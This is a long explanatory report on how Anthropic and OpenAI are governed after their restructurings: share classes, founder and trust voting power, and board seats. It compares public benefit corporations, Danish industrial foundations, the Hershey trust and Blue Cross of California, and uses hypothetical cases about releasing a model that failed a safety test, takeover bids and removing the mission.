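Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had sold about 956 million Class A shares to the public at $83 each, and that existing stockholders had sold nearly 24 million more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators before the sale, describes five kinds of common stock, including Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
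|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of four directors | No |
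| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent, but neither could vote those shares on general matters. These Class N shares generally turn into Class A stock when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. OpenAI's Class N stock is almost the reverse, since it gives the OpenAI Foundation its power over directors.

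Founder LLC's members are Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, some decisions need more than a majority. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

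The Class F share always has 50.1 percent of the total votes, or about 1,004 for every 1,000 that Class A holders have, so selling more Class A stock can't dilute it. In most companies with founder control, the founders lose power as they sell their own stock, but Anthropic's founders could sell all of theirs and still control the general vote.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, counting options, which were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's own shares at 1.6 percent of the total vote. Adding the Class F share gives the seven about 61 percent together. The 980 million shares sold in the offering carry only 6 or 7 percent.

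### Who fills the seventh seat

The board has seven seats. According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, the general vote elects three directors and the Trust elects four, but one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. The Associated Press also reported a condition on one of the Trust's seats, while some other press accounts gave the Trust four seats without mentioning a condition.

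The director in this seat can cast the deciding vote when the board is divided. The trustees can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026), which summarizes the AP's reporting. If the company and the trustees disagree about the seat, the employees vote on it.

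The trustees can thus freely choose three directors, the founders can elect three through the Class F share, and the last director needs support from both sides or from the employees. Anthropic accurately states that the Trust elects a majority, but the trustees can't choose that majority alone.

The Trust's own power makes this condition possible. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company," and Anthropic counts as one because the Trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. That committee can object to the trustees' choice of director.

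Ordinary investors no longer have their own board seat after Anthropic's listing, because whoever holds the Class F share can decide all three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. Anthropic created the investors' seat in 2023 for those in its third major funding round and later ones, so that their views would be "directly represented on the board into the future." Yasmin Razavi held it in October 2026.

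### Voting on a risky model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that could help criminals break into hospital computers. The managers want to release it next week, but a pension fund that owns Class A stock wants to wait for better safeguards.

The fund could ask stockholders to vote for a delay, though such a vote is normally only advice to the board. If four founders opposed the proposal, all of the Class F share's 50.1 percent of the vote would go against it, and the four founders' own stock would bring the opposition to about 56.5 percent. The proposal would fail even if the other three founders and every other Class A holder supported it. If the founders split three to three and the seventh abstained, the Class F votes would follow the Class A votes, and the proposal would pass easily.

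Amazon and Google couldn't vote their Class N shares, and the trustees couldn't vote either. Employees could vote any Class A shares they owned, but Class E stock carries no vote on this matter.

The trustees would have to act through the board, where four of the seven directors must support a delay. They could urge the three directors they had freely chosen to support it, and replace any who refused. They would then need a fourth vote from the director in the seventh seat. If that director sided with the managers, the trustees could try to appoint someone else, but the nominating committee could object and the employees would decide. So the trustees could probably stop the release with the employees' support, but would probably fail without it unless one of the founders' directors joined them.

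In November 2023 OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive. Anthropic's might do the same, but the number of votes each employee gets from Class E stock depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The employees with the most votes may therefore worry less about what a delay would do to the share price.

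Directors whom the Trust appoints don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. They have the ordinary balancing duty of PBC directors, so they may weigh lost sales against the danger to hospitals, which OpenAI's mission-only rule forbids its directors to do on safety questions. The members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee, who were Narasimhan and Liddell in late October, have the same balancing duty.

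The trustees can't directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says they can only change the directors, who could then dismiss him. Anthropic has presented this limit as an advantage. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that it could happen.

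### Overruling the trustees after the listing

Before the listing, critics worried that large investors would use the failsafe provisions to get rid of the Trust. The new stock classes have made the founders more important than those investors. Any supermajority counted in general votes now needs the Class F share, so outside investors can't reach one alone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the Trust.

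This protects the Trust from a company such as Amazon that wanted to remove it for commercial reasons, but not if the founders abandon the mission and persuade their staff to go along. The trustees' independence would matter most in that situation, because the founders already run the company and can elect three of its directors.

### When the founders leave

The founders' voting power can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end their voting power. The Trust would then keep its right to appoint directors, and Class A stockholders would elect the other directors and decide general matters.

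Class A stockholders still wouldn't be able to replace their directors quickly. Once the Class F stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. Companies used to adopt such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock ending up with someone who doesn't share its mission. In that case, directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules in the company's certificate.

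Five of the seven founders would have to leave before the 90 days began. The founders are still working together more than five years after leaving OpenAI. Mowshowitz expects the arrangement to last past the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the founders would hold their votes during the period the Trust was designed for.

### What Anthropic told its investors

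Anthropic warned buyers of its stock that its structure could cost them money, because it might delay or give up business opportunities to pursue its public benefit. In a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic said its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A stock, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

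Anthropic also warned that its arrangements could make it harder to buy the company against its wishes or to remove directors by a stockholder vote. It added that the trustees, Founder LLC and individual founders might have different interests from other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which summarizes a CNBC report.

Companies list many risks in these filings, partly because it is harder for investors to sue over a danger they were told about, so the warnings don't show how much profit Anthropic would give up. But they make it difficult for a later stockholder to claim that the company hid its priorities, which gives directors somewhat more freedom to put the mission first.

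Mowshowitz thinks the filing shows less commitment than Anthropic's other public statements. In his reading, it plays down both the danger of advanced AI and what the company would give up for safety, and it makes clear that Anthropic won't slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry does. The filing also says the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own AI research. Directors who believe this could conclude that caution would harm the mission as well as profits. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument about investment.

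### What the trustees have done

Appointing directors is the only use of the Trust's voting power that Anthropic has announced. Nobody has reported that the trustees have removed a director or blocked a release. They also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), but the company hasn't published the advice. As with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees influence decisions quietly or rarely disagree with the managers.

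By October 2026, Neil Buddy Shah was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization. The newer trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. One seat was vacant.

Anthropic has said that the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in it. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." This matters because the trustees might have to judge a technical dispute, such as whether a model's safeguards are strong enough. Experienced outsiders can ask good questions, but they would need somebody else to assess the answers.

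Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. His move raises a question about trustees' independence. Nothing suggests he acted improperly as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and a trustee who might later want a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Requiring trustees to wait several years before joining the company would remove that incentive.

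### The main criticisms

The most common criticism is that the founders have too much power. Anthropic's public stockholders are in a similar position to Meta's, who have little hope of outvoting Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic's S-1 describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Seven people share the power, so Dario Amodei can't use the Class F share alone. The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their stakes, which lessens their personal interest in profit, though each would still keep about $4 billion at the offering price.

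The founders' control helps the mission if they stay committed to it, since investors can't force them to put profit first. But the public then has to trust the founders' judgment, and a legal structure is supposed to reduce the need for that trust. A founder can also sincerely believe that whatever helps Anthropic succeed helps humanity.

Trustees also depend on the company for information. Anthropic must warn them before certain major events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently powerful model to someone else or of most of the company's shares. In 2023 Anthropic didn't mention any staff for the Trust or any right to attend board meetings, both of which the Memorandum secured at OpenAI. Directors appointed by the Trust can see more, but OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the work than directors are.

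Legal experts have also questioned how anyone would know if Anthropic had kept its promise. According to Ortutay, they think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley thinks the Trust can hold the company accountable only up to a point, because trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them and might not get a majority. He expects the listing to help somewhat, since regulators and investors will ask questions that a private company could ignore.

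Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly." She asked whether Anthropic would loosen its models' limits if customers moved to Chinese models that answer almost anything. A PBC's directors could defend either choice. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics say it later abandoned the idea. Anthropic's purpose has more legal weight than a motto because it is in the certificate of incorporation, but section 365(b) would protect most of the decisions Kreps has in mind.

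The trustees and the founders' votes cannot protect Anthropic from its suppliers. Seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing power, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Microsoft had this kind of leverage over OpenAI without a vote for OpenAI's directors. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence a supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

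Anthropic has the money to resist some of this pressure for now. It kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale, while about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. But its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, so it will need either rapidly growing sales or more outside money.

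In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to offer it as an example for others. It also argued that safety research depends on commercial success, because researchers need access to the most advanced models, which are expensive to build. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the founders' votes and the plans for later boards in the fall of 2026.

### What a charity would add

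Anthropic's assets belong to a business. If it sold its best model cheaply to another company, stockholders might complain that they had lost money, but nobody could argue that the public had lost charitable property. The company can also pay all its profits to stockholders, while whatever the OpenAI Foundation earns from its shares must go to charitable purposes.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from the Trust. The fund plans to give to philanthropic organizations and may directly help people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. It received about 847 million Class N shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offering price. The board may choose to add up to 2 percent more each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone. The fund can't use its shares to influence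 general stockholder votes, so it has no say over Anthropic's models.

No attorney general supervises Anthropic's mission, whereas California's attorney general must be notified before the OpenAI Foundation gives up control of OpenAI Group. If Anthropic's directors, founders and trustees all agreed to weaken its mission, securities law would require them to tell stockholders before a vote, but no public official would be responsible for objecting. A stockholder with $2 million of stock could sue over the balancing duty, but such a suit is hard to win, as MPower's stockholders found. State officials could still bring claims over unsafe testing or misleading statements, as California did against OpenAI in November, under laws that apply to any company.

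## What has happened at other companies with these structures?

OpenAI and Anthropic have operated under their present structures for only a few years. Thousands of smaller businesses have used the PBC form or something close to it, and charities have controlled large companies in Denmark and the United States for about a century. Few of these organizations have had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous product, but their history shows how well PBCs meet the simplest requirement the law places on them, and what charities do with control when a lot of money is at stake.

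### Whether companies report on their public benefit

Most states have a version of the PBC, usually called a benefit corporation. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) used public records to confirm nearly 7,000 of them in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing with the state in April 2026.

Many of these laws require more reporting than Delaware's. They usually require an annual report that assesses the company against an outside standard. The company must post the report online or give it to anyone who asks, so outsiders can check whether companies comply.

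Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for benefit reports from 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. By July 2014, 23 of them had closed or merged. Of the remaining 100, 76 had websites, which Murray searched. Murray tried to contact the other 24, but only two replied, and both said they had no report. In total, Murray found reports for 8 of the 100 companies, after expecting between 30 and 60.

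Some of the companies that didn't publish reports may barely have been operating, but leaving them out raises the reporting rate only to about 10 percent. One company said it had no report because it had no revenue yet, although the law makes no such exception. Murray also points to weak enforcement. Most states set no specific penalty for a missing report, and a customer can't sue over one.

Later research has looked more at the quality of companies' reports. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, examined 1,530 companies and found that the excellent reports came from firms that already focused on social responsibility or had outside certification. Minnesota gives companies a stronger reason to report, since a PBC there must file every year to keep its status, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Information*. *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026)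 used a language model to score every report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024 on a five-part scale. Companies certified by B Lab wrote longer and better reports, but some of them were probably more committed to begin with, since companies choose whether to seek certification.

Murray's search would be hard to repeat in Delaware, where OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, because Delaware's reports go to stockholders and the Grunin Center couldn't find a complete public list of the state's PBCs. The law professor Michael Dorff has described these statutes as "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools." Joo (2026) agrees, though with less optimism, in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*. The form may help a company that wants to serve the public, but Murray's count supports Dorff's point about enforcement,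 since most of the companies Murray checked ignored a duty that would have taken a few days' work.

### Who invests in PBCs

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) tested whether investors avoid companies whose directors can lawfully put something else ahead of profit. It matched a list of PBCs from Delaware's Secretary of State with a commercial database of startup funding, and found 707 funding rounds at 295 PBCs, including MPower, between 2013 and 2019. The rounds were worth more than $2.5 billion in total.

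Nine of the top ten investors, ranked by the total size of the rounds they joined, were conventional profit-seeking investors, including Google Ventures, SoftBank and Andreessen Horowitz. Only the Omidyar Network described itself as investing for social impact. Ten companies, led by the insurer Lemonade with $480 million, received more than half of the money.

The researchers then compared these rounds with about 22,000 that the same investors had joined at ordinary startups. The table gives the median round at each stage, from the accelerators that back brand-new companies to the venture capital funds that back established ones.

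| Stage | Ordinary startups | PBCs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $120,000 | $85,000 |
| Seed | $1.82 million | $1.6 million |
| Early venture capital | $7.05 million | $4.52 million |
| Later venture capital | $21 million | $5 million |

The funding gap starts small and becomes very wide. PBCs still raised less after adjustment for company age, stage, industry and year. Investors may grow more cautious about the form as the sums grow, or founders who choose it may run businesses that need less money. The data can't separate these explanations. The comparison covers only investors who had backed at least one PBC, so it leaves out any who refuse to back them.

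PBCs that sell to consumers raised about twice as much per company as other PBCs. This could be because some companies use the label as marketing, which critics call "purpose washing," or because customers prefer these companies and investors notice. Dorff and colleagues concluded that PBC status was probably a secondary consideration for most investors, who tolerated it when they liked the business.

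AI companies have broken this pattern. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing alone, more than 30 times what all 295 companies raised in seven years. Investors will evidently accept a PBC at any size if they expect enough growth, so their investment is weak evidence of whether they expect the mission to cost them anything.

### Listed PBCs, Etsy and xAI

By 2024, only 19 PBCs had ever had publicly traded stock, not counting those that listed by merging with a shell company. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) compares their charters with those of ordinary listed companies of similar size and age, 359 charters in all, to see whether the PBCs had added to the statute's weak protections for their mission. Some had added several provisions, others none, and most fell in between. PBCs whose law firms had more experience with the form were more likely to have added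 protections. Dammann therefore blames inexperience for some of the weak charters and advises lawmakers not to rush into stricter rules.

The best-known listed PBCs chose benefits that fit comfortably with their business:

- Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became a PBC in February 2021 after its stockholders voted for the change. It was the first large listed company to switch. Its stated benefits are to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs.
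- Lemonade was already a PBC when it listed in July 2020, and its charitable giving is also part of its sales pitch.
- Warby Parker wasn't a PBC in November 2020, when Dorff and colleagues looked it up, but it was by the time its stock began trading in September 2021. It gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells. The donated glasses are a much cheaper kind, so the policy costs less than it seems to.

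These companies' public benefits are real even when they are also profitable. But their directors have rarely had to choose between profit and the public good, a choice that AI companies expect to face.

Etsy, which Dorff and colleagues call a "cautionary tale," came closer to a real conflict. The online marketplace went public in 2015 with a certification from B Lab, whose rules would eventually have required it to become a PBC or change its charter in a similar way. In 2017 activist investors demanded higher profits, and Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut jobs. That November it announced that it would not convert and would give up its certification. CNA reported that legal uncertainty was one of its reasons. That uncertainty was real, but the order of events suggests that investor pressure mattered too.

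Elon Musk set up his AI company, xAI, as a Nevada benefit corporation in March 2023, but state records show that it had given up the status by May 9, 2024. About three months later, Musk sued OpenAI in federal court for abandoning its charitable mission. xAI announced neither the change nor a reason for it, and the public learned of it only when CNBC reported it in August 2025. Nothing suggests that xAI broke the law, but its case shows that a private company can drop the status more than a year before the public finds out.

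### Danish industrial foundations

Denmark has the most evidence on charities that control companies. Its industrial foundations own businesses and are typically meant both to run them profitably and to give surplus income to causes such as scientific research (Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*). Their companies, which include the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, make up about a tenth of Danish private business.

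Foundation-owned companies did better than other companies in two studies, though an economist might expect them to do badly. The foundation has no owner who gets rich if the company succeeds, and it often keeps most of its wealth in a single firm. Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) examined the accounts of Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the rest. Thomsen later studied 318 listed firms between 2000 and 2020 and found that the foundation-owned ones were more profitable than family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, a business school's summary of Thomsen's talk.

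*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, by Thomsen and three co-authors, found that foundation-owned companies have very stable ownership, replace managers less often than other companies and borrow little. Thomsen also reports that industrial foundations last five times longer than other types of companies. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* attributes this to owners who care more about a thriving company than about quick profit.

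Selection could explain much of that number. Founders who leave a company to a foundation have usually built a successful one. Most businesses that fail do so young, before a founder would consider such a gift, so foundation-owned companies would outlive the average even if the foundation contributed nothing. A company that its owner won't sell also can't disappear in a takeover, which is how many healthy companies end. Selection affects the profitability results less because Thomsen compared companies of similar size. Still, two companies of the same size may have had very different prospects when one founder chose a foundation and the other didn't.

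The studies make it hard to argue that control by a charity ruins a business, which is the worry investors raise most often, but they don't prove that foundations make companies last. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the international research, adds that success depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted."

The evidence on social behavior is thinner. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that, in a study of companies in 28 countries, foundation-owned ones scored about 8 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings cover matters such as emissions and board practices, but they don't measure whether a company would give up a profitable product because it might hurt strangers. Thomsen said that in practice a foundation's business purpose usually dominates.

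The Novo Nordisk Foundation recently used its control of Novo Nordisk to change the company's board. It has about 77 percent of the votes but only 28 percent of the shares. In 2025, as Novo's weight-loss drugs lost ground to Eli Lilly's, the company removed its chief executive. That October, the chair and six other directors said they would leave because the foundation wanted to replace more of the board than they did. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board in November.

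Unlike the firing of Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023, the Novo foundation's decision was not reversed. The foundation held most of the votes in the company itself, and a drug maker keeps its patents and factories when employees quit. The foundation was also trying to make the business more competitive, so investors had less reason to oppose it. Nobody has seen what would happen if the foundation used the same votes to make Novo sell less.

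### How Pennsylvania kept Hershey

The American case closest to OpenAI's is the chocolate maker Hershey. Its founder, Milton Hershey, left control of the company to a charitable trust that pays for a boarding school for poor children. The trust had about 30 percent of the stock and more than 75 percent of the votes, and the school had about 1,700 pupils (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

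More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey, so the school's future depended on the price of cocoa and the skill of the company's managers. The office of the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged the trustees to spread their investments. On July 25, 2002, the press reported that the trustees planned to sell control of the company, and the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day.

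People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs and held rallies against the sale. Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop it. He argued that the public at large is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust and that layoffs would harm the public. The trustees answered that a charity benefits the public by achieving its particular purpose, and that the trust's founding document named only the school. On September 4 a judge sided with Fisher and temporarily blocked the sale.

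The trustees kept collecting bids while they appealed. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. On September 17, after ten hours of argument, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every offer. The share price fell almost 12 percent the next day, to $65.

Klick and Sitkoff used an event study, which measures how much a stock's price moves on the day of some news, beyond what the wider market's movement would predict. They estimated that stopping the sale cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion in total. The trust's share of the loss was roughly $850 million, or $500,000 for each child at the school.

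The children's loss is less certain than the trust's. The trust's income already exceeded the school's costs, and the judge thought the trust didn't need the sale to meet any need it could foresee. The school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963, although the trust had grown enormously, so another $850 million might have stayed in the endowment unspent. The $850 million estimate also rests on one company's share price over a few days, and part of the jump in price may have reflected hopes that a buyer would overpay.

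Even so, the school does not seem to have gained much. Fisher protected local jobs, and his campaign advertisements claimed he had saved more than 6,000, but the protection didn't last. Hershey announced layoffs in 2007. Fisher lost the election. Ten trustees gave up their seats, and the four new ones all came from central Pennsylvania. In November 2002 the state enacted a law requiring trustees in this position to consider the local economy. If the attorney general objects to a sale, the trustees must prove that it is necessary, for instance to keep the company viable or to avoid harming the charity's purpose.

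Attorneys general represent the public, but only voters in their own state elect them. California's condition that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state seems to partly reflect this local interest. The Hershey case also shows how much power an attorney general can have. Attorney General Fisher beat trustees whom most legal experts expected to win on appeal, partly because the fight itself made them give up.

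### Blue Cross of California

Other charities have sold control, and Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, got one of the largest sums. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the stock to the public. The state didn't initially make it pay anything to charity, reasoning that the insurer itself was still a nonprofit.

Consumer groups objected that the whole value of the business belonged to the public. In 1996 the insurer completed its conversion, and two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received cash and stock worth more than $3 billion. Both still make grants to improve health care in the state.

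The public did well financially, mostly because outsiders kept pressing after the first deal. The foundations can pay for a clinic, but they have no more say than any other charity over what WellPoint's successor charges or which treatments it covers. OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 would likewise have left its charity with a large endowment and no control. Giving up control for money was easier to defend for an insurer, since California had many others and the foundations could spend the money on health care directly.

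### What carries over to AI companies

A foundation or trust can keep voting control of a company for a long time without owning most of its stock. Hershey's trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation each controlled a listed company with less than a third of its stock, so the OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent is not unusually low. OpenAI is unusual in how much more money it may need. Danish foundation-owned companies borrow cautiously, and a company that pays for its growth out of profits seldom has to ask outsiders for anything. An AI company that must raise tens of billions of dollars every year has to keep investors willing to fund it, however its charter assigns votes.

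AI companies also move faster. The Danish results come from companies that plan over decades, while OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model and then released it within four weeks in 2026. A PBC's report can arrive two years after the decisions it describes. Courts can act quickly when there is a single transaction to stop, but no one gets notice of a decision to skip a safety test. Fisher got an injunction 12 days after asking for one, which suggests that the 21 days' notice OpenAI's charity must give California could be enough if the attorney general acts at once.

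Hershey's workers knew they were at risk, lived in one town and could vote for governor, and they put up yard signs within weeks. The people a careless AI release might hurt could live anywhere, and most won't know beforehand that they are at risk, so they can't organize in the same way.

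## Can a public benefit corporation replace nonprofit control?

A PBC's directors may put the public ahead of profit, but the PBC form alone gives nobody outside the company the power to make them do so. How much that matters depends on the decision. Three hypothetical cases show how four structures differ: an ordinary Delaware corporation, a PBC with no added safeguards, a PBC with a trust like Anthropic's, and a PBC that a charity controls on the terms OpenAI accepted in 2025.

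### A profitable model fails a safety test

Suppose testers find that a finished model can guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water system. Fixing the fault would take six months and cost $1.5 billion in sales. No law forbids releasing the model as it is.

An ordinary company's directors may delay releasing the model. They must inform themselves and act in stockholders' interests, so they can't give up $1.5 billion purely for the sake of strangers. But a competent lawyer can nearly always find some benefit to stockholders. Here, the directors can reason that an attack would bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and a court would almost certainly accept that. They may also release the model, because they owe no duty to the people who drink the water. A stockholder could sue over either choice but would probably lose, and electing different directors would work better.

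The directors of a PBC can delay releasing a model without making a business case. They must weigh the lost sales, the people at risk and the company's named benefit, but they may still release the model. A stockholder with a large enough stake could sue them for failing to balance these interests, though the safe harbor would probably defeat the suit. An ordinary board could also delay the release, so the PBC form mostly changes the reasons directors can honestly record in the minutes.

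A trust adds people who can replace the directors. Anthropic's trustees could remove a director who voted for the release, but they can freely choose only three of the seven directors. Their job is to see that the company balances its interests responsibly, so a trustee who sincerely thought the $1.5 billion mattered more would not break any rule.

Control by a charity doesn't automatically change the directors' duty either. Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a May letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors elected to a PBC's board by a charity have the same balancing duty as directors elected by investors. If the charity's directors released the model, the charity could fire them, but their replacements would have the same duty and face the same facts, so they might feel bound to make the same choice.

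OpenAI's certificate of incorporation avoids this by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release, even if the company's directors want to proceed. If the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, an attorney general could sue the charity's directors for breaching their duty.

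A company doesn't need a charity to adopt a mission-only rule. Delaware lets any corporation define its directors' powers in its certificate of incorporation, as long as the terms don't conflict with state law. A charity adds a controlling stockholder with its own legal duty to make directors follow the rule.

### A careless bidder offers a large premium

Now suppose the company's shares trade at $50. A rival that does much less safety testing offers $75 in cash for each of them.

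An ordinary board may refuse the offer if it sincerely believes the company is worth more. It can't refuse on the grounds that the rival would endanger the public, since stockholders who have sold for cash have no stake in what happens afterward. If the directors decide to sell, they must seek the best price. Stockholders can sue directors who don't, or elect a board that will accept the $75.

A PBC's directors may turn down a bid on safety grounds even if they think the price is fair, and the July 2026 ruling in the MPower case supports them. They may also accept it. The protection therefore depends on who sits on the board. The bidder can campaign to replace the directors, and stockholders who expect a 50 percent gain have good reason to vote for its candidates.

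If a trust elects most of the board, the bidder would have to win over trustees who make no money from the sale. At Anthropic, the bidder would also need the founders, who hold a majority of the general votes. Each founder's stock was worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 50 percent premium would add about $10 billion, though the founders have promised to give most of their wealth away. If the founders wanted to sell, the trustees could stop them only through the board, and would need the support of the director in the shared seventh seat.

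OpenAI Group can't be sold without the OpenAI Foundation's written consent, and the Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before giving it. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a 50 percent premium would add about $100 billion for charity. The Foundation's directors would have to decide whether that money would serve the mission better than control does.

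Not For Private Gain argued in April 2025 that no price could be high enough to justify selling control, and compared the sale to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. The comparison is strongest if one developer is far ahead. If several companies are close to building the same technology, controlling one of them protects the public less, and a director could reasonably think the money would do more good spent on defenses against all of them. An attorney general who disagreed would have to persuade a judge.

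### Most stockholders want to remove the mission

An ordinary company usually has no mission in its certificate of incorporation, and its managers can drop any slogan it has without anyone's approval.

In a PBC, stockholders can't amend the certificate alone, because the board must first propose the change. Directors may refuse to propose an amendment that would end the duty to consider the public, and the balancing duty presumably applies to that decision. But a majority of stockholders can then elect directors who will propose the amendment, and vote to approve it.

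At Anthropic, investors other than the founders have about 39 percent of the general votes, so they couldn't remove the mission even if they all agreed. The founders could win a stockholder vote to remove it, but four of the seven directors would first have to propose the amendment, and the trustees could try to prevent that through the directors they choose. The founders and employees together can apparently overrule the trustees, so the mission ultimately depends on the people who work there.

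Even if OpenAI's investors owned three quarters of the company and voted unanimously, they could not end the Foundation's control without its consent. The Foundation's directors would breach their duty if they consented merely to please investors. California's attorney general would also get 21 days' notice, and could use that time to ask a court to block the change.

The table shows who could protect the mission in each case if the people making the decision preferred the money.

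| Structure | Releasing the failed model | Selling to the careless bidder | Removing the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Stockholders, by electing new directors | Stockholders, by refusing to sell | Usually no mission in the certificate |
| PBC alone | Stockholders, by electing new directors or through a suit that is hard to win | Stockholders, by refusing to sell | The board, until stockholders replace it |
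| PBC with a trust, as at Anthropic | Trustees, by replacing directors, within limits | Trustees through their directors, or the founders by vote | Trustees through their directors, or the founders by vote |
| PBC under a charity, as at OpenAI | The charity's committee, or an attorney general who sues the charity's directors | The charity, by refusing consent, or an attorney general in court | The charity, by refusing consent, or an attorney general in court |

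A PBC comes closest to replacing a charity when its directors want to be careful and need legal protection to do so. It is weakest when the owners want to abandon the mission, because they make the final decision.

### OpenAI's case for replacing control

OpenAI argued in December 2024 that ending the charity's control would serve the mission. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness."

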